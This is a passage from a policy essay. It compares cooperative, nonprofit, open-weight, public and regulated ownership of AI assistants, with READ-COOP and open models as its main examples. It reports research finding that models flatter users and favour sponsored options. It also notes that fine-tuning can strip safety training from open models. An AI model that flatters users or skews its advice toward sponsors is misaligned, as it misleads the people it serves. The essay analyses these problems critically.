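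Members would agree more easily on some rules, such as a ban on secret fees from retailers. Once the laptop buyer understands the incentive, she can vote for such a ban without noticing each missing memory upgrade, and auditors can then check the accounts for payments. A large cooperative could therefore work reasonably well if members voted on a few rules about money and data and individually adjusted how the model talked to them. If even this proved too difficult, a nonprofit would be the natural fallback. Hansmann saw nonprofits as suited to cases where customers need protection but are too scattered or poorly informed to control the provider themselves.

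### One large cooperative or several small ones

Small cooperatives could avoid some of the disagreements, because doctors, archivists or speakers of one language have more in common than the users of a general chatbot do. Each group could train a model for its own needs, and members who lost a vote could move to another cooperative. Their biases would also differ. A farmers' assistant might favour farm subsidies and a doctors' assistant might favour more medical care, but neither group would have a reason to protect a laptop retailer's commission.

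Splitting users among many cooperatives costs more per member, because each cooperative must pay for its own model. If adapting and maintaining a model costs $10 million a year, a cooperative with a million members pays $10 per member. Ten cooperatives with 100,000 members each would pay $100 per member. If the ten shared a base model that cost $9 million and each spent $1 million on its own version, the total would be $19 million, or $19 per member. But any fault in the shared model would reach all ten versions unless somebody trained it out.

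Hansmann's theory therefore suggests small cooperatives for groups with a shared task, linked by a common supplier of models and computing power. It gives less support to a single cooperative for all chatbot users. The one well-documented AI cooperative fits this pattern.

### READ-COOP and its members

Transkribus is a service that turns images of old handwriting into searchable text. Universities developed it with €10.6 million from two European research projects, the second of which ended in June 2019. To keep it running, its developers then founded READ-COOP, a European Cooperative Society based in Innsbruck, Austria. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed history of READ-COOP, but it is an insiders' account, since seven of its nine authors were on the cooperative's board.

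READ-COOP must try to make a profit, which it reinvests, so it is not a nonprofit. In October 2024, it had 227 members and 235,000 registered user accounts, or about one member for every thousand accounts. READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* now puts membership at more than 250 institutions and individuals in over 35 countries.

An individual pays €250 for a share, which carries one vote, and €62.50 a year after that. An institution pays €1,000 for its first vote, can buy up to five votes for €5,000, and pays an annual fee of €250. Any further shares carry no votes. Individuals make up 45% of members and own 10% of the shares. The general meeting of members has the final say, and a board of up to five directors, at least two of them employees, manages the business. Members also discuss prices and planned features with staff at monthly meetings and online.

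The share of members who attend the annual meeting has halved since 2020, although the number attending has roughly doubled:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 55 | 87 | 113 | 147 | 209 | 255 |
| Attending in person or by proxy | 34 | 49 | 41 | 58 | 61 | 75 |
| Attendance as a share of members | 62% | 56% | 36% | 39% | 29% | 29% |
| Share of all votes represented | 82% | 69% | 54% | 51% | 36% | 41% |

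Terras and colleagues note that this is still high for a cooperative, since earlier research found that at least 95% of members typically take no part in governance. But the decline as membership grew is a warning for anyone who hopes to run a cooperative with millions of members.

Membership fees cover very little of READ-COOP's spending. At the 2024 rates, 227 members would contribute about €38,000 a year, while the cooperative employed 36 people, equivalent to about 21 full-time staff. Most of its money has to come from selling the service. Users buy credits to process pages, some subscribe, and national archives and other institutions pay for large projects. After rapid growth, READ-COOP cut its staff slightly in early 2024, which reduced personnel costs from 85% of turnover to 70%. Three of the five directors worked without a salary at the time. Users received 100 free credits a month,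 but eight of the 34 members who answered a 2023 survey named cost as a drawback.

Besides its research grants, the cooperative started with advantages that few others will have, including working software, 20,000 registered users and contracts with the national archives of the Netherlands and Finland. Members can sell their shares back only at face value, so investors cannot gain by selling them. This protects the cooperative from speculation but makes it hard to raise money for an expensive model. Terras and colleagues cite research in which 80% of cooperatives survived their first five years, compared with 44% of companies in general. They also cite a finding that cooperatives have a negligible share of the online platform market, mainly because they struggle to raise start-up money.

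### What READ-COOP's users control

Transkribus users directly control some of its training. They can correct the transcripts of their own documents and use them to train a model for a particular handwriting. They had trained more than 2,000 such models by the end of the European project, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Staff make the technical decisions about the shared models, and members influence those decisions through consultations and by contributing data. Dutch archives, for example, supplied text for a model that gets about one character in twenty wrong.

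READ-COOP also trains its shared models on other users' transcripts. It says it obtains their consent, but only members can vote on the policy. Nobody can download the models and run them elsewhere. Terras and colleagues defend this restriction as protection against large AI companies that might copy the cooperative's work. In a critical review of the paper's first version, the researcher Thibault Clérice compared the use of customers' data to OpenAI's practice and argued that the closed models help keep users from leaving.

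In Hansmann's theory, customers who cannot easily leave a firm benefit most from owning it. An archive that has trained dozens of models on Transkribus, for example, has a strong reason to want a vote on its prices. But most users who would find it just as hard to leave are not members of READ-COOP, the cooperative that runs Transkribus, so they deal with it as they would with any other supplier.

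Clérice also doubted that the cooperative form caused Transkribus's success, since Transkribus was the first service of its kind and people tend to adopt what their colleagues use. He asked what remains of the argument if members join for the discount. READ-COOP's *Join us, become part of the revolution of handwritten text recognition* advertises discounts, free credits and early access to features alongside voting rights. Seven of the 34 survey respondents cited saving money as a reason for joining, seven cited supporting further development, and only three cited influence over the cooperative's direction. More than half had joined in the cooperative's first 18 months, so these answers probably exaggerate how involved the average member is.

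Transkribus's output is also easier for an owner to check than a general assistant's. A historian can compare the transcript with the page and count the errors. She and a national archive have similar interests, since both want accurate text at a low price. READ-COOP therefore shows that users can own a working AI business and influence its tools, but it offers little evidence on whether they could detect and correct a model that gives skewed advice, or agree on what unskewed advice would be.

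### Other user-owned projects

Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other legally established cooperative that openly develops and runs its own AI platform for others to use. Most related projects give people control over something other than an AI platform. MIDATA, which Swiss researchers founded in 2015, lets people control the use of their health data. PescaData helps small fishing organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean collect data and make financial decisions. A member of a data cooperative might refuse to let a company train on her records, or demand payment for them, but neither power lets her decide what the company rewards its model for.

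Some technology cooperatives that offer machine learning expertise, such as Animorph in Britain and Fiqus in Argentina, belong to their workers rather than their customers, so their customers are in the same position as those of any other contractor. The workers may have better reasons than distant shareholders to refuse a dishonest project, but they also depend on the income from it.

Promoters of "user-owned AI" often propose digital tokens in place of cooperative shares. Terras and colleagues describe decentralised autonomous organisations, which record members' rights on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and let members vote on rules without a central authority. A token can represent ownership, membership and voting rights, and selling tokens can bring in money that a cooperative would struggle to raise. But if votes are allocated by the number of tokens held, a wealthy buyer can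 outvote thousands of users, whereas READ-COOP limits every institution to five votes. People who buy tokens hoping the price will rise are investors, even if they also use the model. They would gain from the retailer's commission whenever it raised the value of their tokens, and could vote to keep it.

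## The case for open-weight release

Public bodies, nonprofits and cooperatives all change who owns the provider, which supporters of open weights think may be unnecessary. If anyone can download a capable model and change its objectives, then a town library, a consumer group or the user herself can act as a provider, even though a profit-seeking company did the expensive training. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in an August 2026 essay, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

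### How outsiders change an open model

Whoever runs a model writes the instructions that precede each conversation, so the easiest way to change its behavior is to rewrite them. A library could tell the model to list repairs before new purchases and connect it to a directory of local repair shops instead of a retailer's checkout. This requires no further training, but the model may follow the instructions inconsistently where they conflict with its trained behavior.

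Fine-tuning goes further, because it trains the model again and changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, which the library's staff might write for 2,000 questions about faulty devices. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more common. The library would choose the grader and could have it reward any answer that mentions the cheap options. Meta released its model Muse Spark Open with tools for both methods, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

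The library could also run the model on its own computers. Then no outside company would see the conversations, insert advertisements or replace the model overnight. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts open models, recommends Meta's small Muse Glimmer for this kind of private use, with free programs such as llama.cpp. Glimmer's 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, take up about 15 gigabytes of memory. The woman's slow laptop probably lacks that much, so she would need somebody else to run the model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and would need about 408 gigabytes at the same compression, although it uses only 42 billion parameters at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes it for Apple's M5 Ultra desktop computers.

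Many organisations already adapt models they could not have afforded to train. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. The SpeakLeash Foundation, a Polish nonprofit, built its Bielik models on a model from the French company Mistral. AI Singapore based later versions of SEA-LION on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. A developer of Typhoon, a Thai model from a bank's innovation arm, said the team had wanted something cheaper and easier to customise.

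Large companies also build on open models. Wang Zhiyuan's *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (2026), a commentary on the spread of Chinese models abroad, reports that the maker of the coding tool Cursor trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Wang adds that the legal AI company Harvey and the information company Thomson Reuters have also switched to Chinese open models.

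These projects mostly changed a model's languages or its skill at a particular job. They are good evidence that outsiders can redirect a model cheaply, but they were not designed to remove a commercial motive from its advice. El and Zou's experiment is closer to that, because they trained two open models towards a new goal, winning approval. No company could stop them, whereas OpenAI blocked the election training for its closed model. A retailer could likewise download the library's model and train it to sell laptops.

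### What outsiders cannot easily change

Fine-tuning starts from the original model and usually stays close to it. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far away, because a model that pursues its score without restraint can lose other abilities. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, *r*(*y*) the grader's score and *β* the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best possible result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

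*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Suppose the original model mentions the memory upgrade in 1% of answers, and the library's grader gives one point for mentioning it and none otherwise. With *β* at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a mention by about 55, so the model mentions the upgrade in about 36% of answers. With *β* at 0.1, it does so in more than 99%, but its other abilities are at greater risk. If the model never learned that this laptop accepts more memory, *p*₀ is close to zero, so training has almost nothing to multiply.

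Other inherited traits are harder to see. One is the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces before the model processes it. AI Singapore's developers found Gemma's better suited to Southeast Asian languages than Llama's. Researchers have also found rare sequences of these pieces that make models fail in strange but repeatable ways, partly because the models saw them too seldom in training. Linåker and colleagues note that outsiders can check this explanation much more easily when the developer publishes the training data, but few developers do. Lü Qian (2026) points out in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, an article on how Chinese open models are changing AI prices, that Llama, Qwen and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models come without it.

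Anyone who adapts a model also depends on the original company for the next version. Licences add limits. Meta's licence for Llama requires adapted models to keep the Llama name and requires the largest users to apply for permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, at a time when Cursor's revenue was about $167 million a month, according to Wang. Within a day, a developer found the model's name in an identifier that the software exposed.

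Moonshot seeks payment as well as credit for the newer Kimi K3. A company that sells access to the model and has taken in more than $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate contract, and Lü reports that Moonshot's share can reach 30%. A town library could still run the model itself, but these terms could raise the price of renting access from a large host. Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which imposes few conditions on anyone.

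### Why companies release weights

Linåker and colleagues found social, economic and technological motives for releasing models openly. Some are more durable than others. A publicly funded developer's duty to share its work, for example, does not disappear when a competitor falls behind. The National Library of Norway releases whatever the law allows because the government pays for its work. Germany's Fraunhofer institute gave the same reason for releasing Teuken-7B, which took 800,000 hours of publicly funded processor time to train.

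Companies release weights when they expect to gain from it. Meta's interviewee described spreading Llama across glasses, phones and medical devices, and Zuckerberg has said that wider use helps improve Llama. Others wanted to recruit talent or become known, since a model kept inside the company gets no public attention. Lü adds that strong open models reduce the profits that closed rivals can make. Most projects had only one interviewee, and the sample did not include Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the interviews offer little direct evidence about the companies whose open models now matter most.

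Releasing weights also gives outsiders little say over the original model. In company-led projects, outsiders can make requests, but the company decides. Even the BigScience project, in which more than 1,000 volunteers helped build the BLOOM model, left final decisions to an executive of its sponsor, Hugging Face. SpeakLeash's founders likewise decide how to train the Bielik model, although its community contributed over 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic language.

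Meta's recent history suggests how quickly a company can change its policy on releasing weights. It had released Llama's weights since 2023, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August it launched version 1.2, also closed, and five days later promised to release the weights, as Patience (2026) describes in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. It released them in October as Muse Spark Open. By then it had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

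| Company | Weights released | Closed or restricted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama, from 2023; Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nolan; Kitson |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026, the first from its top "Max" range | Reportedly plans to charge large commercial users | Lü |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 and K3 | Large hosts of K3 need a paid contract | Lü |
| OpenAI | Two gpt-oss models, August 2025 | Its most advanced models | Linåker and colleagues; Nolan |
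| xAI | Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 | Grok 4.6 | Lü |

Recent moves have mostly been towards openness, but often with conditions. Companies also tend to hold back their best model or charge for heavy use. Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese developers could start charging cloud companies for hosting their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*).

Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If companies give models away to catch up, they may stop once they lead. But some company is always behind, so others could keep releasing open models after any one company stops.

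### What Chinese models add

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. For a business that fears losing access to its model, the model's origin matters less than being able to keep a copy. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models worldwide for 18 days. Wang thinks companies such as Harvey turned to downloadable models because they feared such government orders and price rises by suppliers that might one day compete with them.

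Chinese models contribute less to variety in shopping advice. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, runs some of the world's largest online marketplaces, so it too profits when people buy things. That is a reason to test Qwen for a bias towards purchases, but not evidence that it has one.

Chinese rules in force since 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", which gives developers a reason to make models evasive about the Chinese government. American companies do not have that reason, so a user who asks both an American and a Chinese model about Chinese politics can notice a disagreement that she would not see between two Chinese models.

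A person who compares AI assistants needs to know which models they run on. Composer 2's users could not tell from the product that it was built on Kimi. If many companies build on the same few Chinese models without saying so, someone who consults two assistants may get both answers from the same underlying model.

### An objection from supporters of openness

Downloading a model costs little, but running and improving it can cost a great deal. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models need public support. Joshua Tan also led the *Airbus for AI* proposal, and several of his co-authors build open models.

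Volunteers can write and run ordinary open-source software on their own computers, but a large AI model needs thousands of specialised chips for training and more computing power for every answer. Tan and colleagues compare this to a library whose books are free but whose collection is so large that visitors must hire a private guide, so the people who can afford one get most of the benefit.

Developers of open models also learn less from users. A company that runs a popular assistant can study millions of conversations and correct the assistant's mistakes. When hundreds of organisations run separate copies of an open model, each sees only its own users' complaints. Private hosting protects the library's visitors from advertisers, but it also prevents developers from learning from those visitors' experience when training the next version. Tan and colleagues want governments to fund shared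 data, further training and the computers that run open models, all managed by institutions accountable to the public.

One reply is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that these services may not last and that companies can change their terms. These risks are smaller for a model with a permissive licence, because another host can take over. In August, for example, DeepSeek raised its peak price for V4 Pro's output from 6 yuan to 27 yuan per million tokens, the units in which providers measure text. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host of the same model, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or switch models.

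Tan and colleagues disagree with those who expect open models to catch up without government help. They argue that well-funded companies trained most of the strongest open models, so progress depends on those companies' choices. They name the nonprofit LAION as an exception because its image and audio models have been widely adopted, but LAION trained them on public supercomputers. Their paper also cites a report that Meta was abandoning open models after Llama 4. Meta has since released Muse Spark Open, which weakens the example, but two changes of policy in one year support their wider complaint about relying on a single company.

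A government could instead regulate private providers. Tan and colleagues also favour regulation, but a rule against skewed advice would not fund the library's computers, and a provider has a reason to please whoever pays. If a retailer sponsors the computers, the library may find it harder to recommend repairs, however open the model is.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A criminal can remove a model's safeguards with the same methods that let a library change its advice. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a dangerous fault for all users at the same time. After releasing the weights, it cannot recall the copies or force anyone to install a correction. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the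 company's internal risk thresholds. But further fine-tuning can weaken such training. Tan and colleagues, who support openness, accept that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers cannot pay for continuous testing.

Attackers already use open models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide illicit access to models that companies host themselves, so withholding weights would not have cut off every source. The NCSC did not estimate how many attacks relied on open models. It found that the attackers exploited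 no new kinds of weakness and that standard precautions would stop nearly everything it had seen. Open models have therefore helped make familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which is serious for organisations that neglect those precautions.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. According to *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026), the Swiss model Apertus could help protect networks against faster and more autonomous attacks, though criminals could exploit the same abilities. A hospital can run an open model inside its own network to look for security flaws without sending details of its systems to an outside company. The hospital also keeps its model if a government restricts closed ones. When the US restricted Anthropic's models in June, a group of security researchers objected that the order would hurt defenders first, according to Wang.

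There are signs that AI in general is helping defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in one month. That figure does not separate open models from closed ones, or AI from other methods. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to work alone. Attackers can also accept many failed attempts, while a hospital cannot let an unreliable program shut down its systems.

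The risk depends on how capable the model is. Giving advice on repairing a laptop takes far less ability than breaking into a well-defended network, so a library could offer that advice with a small model that adds little to what criminals already have. But if users choose assistants mainly for their ability, the library will want the most capable model it can download, and attackers will want that model too.

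## The case against new kinds of owner

Critics of these proposals object for different reasons. Some trust competition, some fear governments more than companies, and some agree that assistants may give skewed advice but would rather pass a law against it. Most of them criticize government ownership, so much of the criticism doesn't apply to charities and cooperatives.

### Companies that have to win customers

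One argument is that users can leave a company that treats them badly. The Cato Institute (2024) considered Google's Gemini ideologically slanted, but argued after its release that Google was entitled to build such a product and users were free to choose another. *Meta's AI Image Tool Pullback* (Cato Institute, 2026) gives a newer example. Meta launched a tool that let people alter pictures from any public Instagram account unless the owner had opted out. Users objected, and Meta quickly withdrew it. Cato's David Inserra concludes that the market can police AI tools, while existing laws punish people who abuse them.

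Companies also make money in different ways. OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans, though it promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they do not influence answers. Anthropic has decided against ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that when a user is sleeping badly, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for a sale.

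The woman with the slow laptop could therefore use Claude, pay for a version of ChatGPT without advertisements, or turn off advertisements in the free version and accept fewer messages a day. She could also check the advice with a repair shop, which would tell her about the memory upgrade. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) argues that competition among sources of information can curb the harm that chatbots do. Anthropic's policy is the sceptics' best evidence, because a profit-seeking company has given up income that could bias its advice. But the company has left itself free to change the policy, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

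New competitors also keep entering the market. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and that prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, from ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, says that an assistant, unlike a social network, does not become much more useful to one person because others use it. This makes the market less likely to end up with a single company.

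Existing law still applies when a company misbehaves. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue that lawmakers should ask what that law covers before adding to it. It may already cover much of what chatbots do wrong. According to *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026), 42 attorneys general warned in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot answers may break consumer protection law.

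### Faults that customers like

Competing products can share a fault even when prices are low and new competitors have entered the market. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for flattery, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

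In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Yet across the experiments, people trusted flattering models more and were more eager to use them again.

Competition hurt Meta's image tool because users could see what it did with their pictures. But competition also rewards flattery, which people enjoy, and does little about a missing memory upgrade that nobody notices. Paying for a subscription may not help either. *Are you the customer, or the product?*, published by the nonprofit AI laboratory LawZero, points out that subscribers' reactions also feed into training. This is a good reply to the sceptics, but it is awkward for supporters of new owners, because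 a charity that needed to attract users would have the same incentive to please them.

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) also doubt that frequent changes of leader protect customers. They warn of a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for as long as it stays ahead. OpenAI had half the market for selling model access to other software at the end of 2023. Two years later it had 27% and Anthropic had 40%. A 40% share is some way from a monopoly, but the OECD expects the risks to competition to grow because a few companies control the chips and data centres that everyone else needs.

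### Government as owner

Critics of government ownership attack different plans. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to own half of each large AI company. He also opposes the Trump administration's talks about taking shares in them or a cut of their profits. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and these partial arrangements "soft". Thierer does not discuss a public model that people could use alongside private ones. In a Washington Examiner article, Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, mainly attacks Ezra Klein's proposal for such a model, and he thinks Sanders's plan would have the same problems.

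Thierer most fears political control over information, because a government that owned part of an AI company could press it to change its model's answers. He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Ownership would also give officials and companies bad incentives. Huddleston and DeHaven, who also criticize government shareholdings, suggest that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares.

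Companies would work harder to please officials than customers. Thierer draws here on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators come to equate the public's interest with that of the companies they regulate. President Jimmy Carter later asked Kahn to help reform the agency that controlled airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the only effective way to help passengers was to abolish it.

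Nighohossian's objections to a public model are mostly practical. He expects it to be obsolete before the government finishes it, and recalls that Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, failed at launch despite years of preparation. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centres and might insist on union labour or American equipment. The model's designers would also have to decide which sources to trust, and whoever was in power might want it to give more weight to the *Wall Street Journal* than to the *New York Times*, or the reverse.

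Thierer also expects government-backed firms to use their protection to shut out new private competitors. That danger looks smaller with the kind of public model Nighohossian describes, for which he expects the government to pay a premium for scarce chips and engineers. If the model is already obsolete when it launches, private companies will lose few customers to it.

### What a public option would avoid

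Supporters of a public option share some of these objections. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that a government with shares in AI companies would start to protect the companies' profits. Their example is Norway, whose national fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this has not made the companies greener and has held the government back from acting on climate change. They would leave AI companies in private hands, tax data centres' energy use and build a separate public model.

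A slanted public assistant would do much less harm in such a market than a government with votes in every company, because people who distrusted the assistant could ask Claude or Gemini instead. Thierer himself values a system with "multiple models, competing perspectives, and diverse sources of knowledge", and a public model could add to that variety. The protection is weaker for people who cannot choose, such as a resident whose welfare office uses only the public assistant.

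It also depends on private rivals remaining. In August 2026, the same two supporters proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) that the United States should turn the two companies into government agencies if they fail in the financial markets. Their proposal would forbid the agencies from taking advertisers' money to promote brands. That ban would deal with the laptop problem, but nationalization would put two of the most capable laboratories under one government, which is the concentration of power that Thierer fears.

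Governments would still have a part in decisions about models' values even if they didn't own AI providers. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) point out that governments already choose AI tools for public work. California gave its employees an assistant called Poppy in 2025, and the Los Angeles Superior Court has hired an AI company to help with research and drafting. Frazier and Reddie want the public to have a say in the values of the models that governments buy.

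### Staff, chips and data centres

*A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) goes through Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal for public AI almost line by line. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and was once a contractor on government supercomputers, but says he is not an expert in AI or policy.

Lockwood thinks Sitaraman and Pascal misunderstand the AI supply chain. They argue for separating cloud companies from model developers by drawing a comparison with railways, which could refuse to carry competitors' coal if they owned coal companies. He objects that coal and railways are each useful in many other markets, whereas a data centre is useless without chips and the chips are useless without a model. He also doubts that controlling several stages of the supply chain is much of an advantage, since Intel designs and manufactures chips while the more successful Nvidia only designs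 them. And because the chip designers all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, a government with its own data centres would still depend on a supplier it did not control.

Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that public service will attract cheaper, "mission-driven" experts, but Lockwood replies that the AI field has no such people. To match private salaries, the government would have to pay some engineers more than the president earns, and slow decisions and bureaucracy would still drive ambitious ones away. A budget deadlock in Congress could also leave a data centre full of expensive chips idle for weeks.

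Lockwood prefers partnerships. The US Department of Energy already provides supercomputers for public research through contractors, and anyone, including the government, can help develop PyTorch, the free software behind much AI training. He also disagrees with those who fear that public AI would crowd out private companies, and sees "zero threat" of that.

The coal comparison holds up fairly well against his criticism, because the danger arises whenever a company supplies its own competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan describe how Anthropic cut off access for Windsurf, a coding tool that ran on Claude by default, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help OpenAI, but Anthropic also sold its own coding tool.

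The staffing objection is harder to answer. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers at their nationalised laboratories on civil service terms and let those who are dissatisfied leave. That could work if private companies had already collapsed, but not while they were still hiring. Supporters can point to Apertus, which Swiss public researchers trained on an existing public supercomputer. Sanders and Schneier accept that its performance does not seriously compete with that of the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. But Apertus does show that a public body can build a model without copying the whole supply chain. A library that adapts an open model needs even less of that chain, and Lockwood recommends something close to public computing power supplied through contractors.

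### Rules that reach every provider

A law could address skewed advice without anyone building a new model. Even Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation to public ownership. A ban on sales commissions would remove one motive for skewed advice from every company. If one person in twenty consults a public assistant, it directly helps only that person, and the other nineteen benefit only if competition improves their own assistants. The ban would protect all twenty, including those who never suspect a problem.

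American lawmakers have proposed many rules for chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 bills in 34 states early in the year and three federal proposals, often prompted by concerns about safety and young people. Several kinds of rule would bear on commercial bias:

- **Advertising.** Some bills would stop companies from selling chat records or using what people type for advertising, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), from a children's advocacy group, would limit the use of chat records for targeted advertising on all chatbots and for users of all ages.
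- **Disclosure.** Representative Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would require AI tools to disclose sponsored content in their responses. Rep. Magaziner's office cites a study in which almost all the models asked to find flights favoured sponsored options over cheaper ones. This is close to the laptop case, though much depends on whether the models had instructions to promote the sponsors.
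- **Liability.** EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) presents the same model bill as a supplement to existing law on product liability, negligence and false advertising. The laptop buyer would probably never sue, because she does not know that she has lost anything, but a state attorney general could act for everyone in her position.
- **Switching.** Competition authorities promised in 2024 to examine how AI companies lock customers in, as Benton Institute's *Joint Statement on Competition in Generative AI Foundation Models and AI Products* records. A right to take saved conversations to another assistant would make leaving easier, but it would help the laptop buyer only if the other assistant gave better advice.

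Ramzanali and Rajan would add a neutrality rule, under which a company that sells access to its model could not unreasonably give its own apps better prices, speed or quality than similar customers get. Their proposal comes from the same Vanderbilt University programme that published Sitaraman and Pascal's case for public AI, so support for rules often accompanies support for public providers.

Rules also have gaps. The laptop buyer can learn from a label that a retailer paid for an answer, but not that the answer leaves out a memory upgrade. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a person. A sponsorship label gives people a stronger reason for doubt, so it might work better, but disclosure may still not be enough.

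A ban on commissions is easier to enforce because investigators can trace payments. But it would not stop flattery, which can also help sell subscriptions. Washington State has tried to address flattery more directly by restricting "manipulative engagement", according to IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*. American laws that dictate what a model may answer could face a constitutional challenge. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that people who design AI systems have free expression rights in their design choices.

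Sanders and Schneier want public AI to complement regulation. For instance, regulators could compare commercial models' answers with unsponsored ones from a public model. But each time a rule fixes a fault in commercial assistants, there is one less reason to fund a public one, and an independent tester might provide the same comparison for less money.

### Another competitor in a race

People who fear very powerful AI object to new providers for a different reason. Laboratories afraid of falling behind may cut short their safety tests, and another strong competitor would add to the pressure. In 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute complained of an out-of-control race and asked all laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Thierer counts the letter among "extreme calls for global development bans". Its reasoning applies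 to any new developer of frontier systems, whoever owns it, although the letter was not a response to proposals for public laboratories.

The history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives this worry some support. Schneier and Sanders recount that the founders of both companies wanted to develop AI more safely than firms like Google and Meta, but then gave in to the same market incentives. They blame the profit motive and argue that public laboratories could cooperate on research and limit training according to its cost and public benefit. This argument fits their plan for governments to take over existing laboratories. If a government instead built a new one, the private laboratories would not have to slow down, and the government might want to beat a foreign rival.

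Sitaraman and Pascal give another reason for a public laboratory at the frontier. They would prefer public employees in a secure facility to be the first to encounter any dangerous model, because companies have a commercial reason to release models without enough testing. Lockwood answers that the leading companies guard their work at least as closely as the government does and would not immediately release such a model to the public.

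A new provider could also avoid the safety objection by staying away from the frontier, since a cooperative that adapts an open model gives the leading laboratories little reason to hurry. But a weaker assistant also puts less pressure on companies to improve their own, so this approach works less well for supporters who want a public model to set the standard for the whole market.

### The facts in dispute

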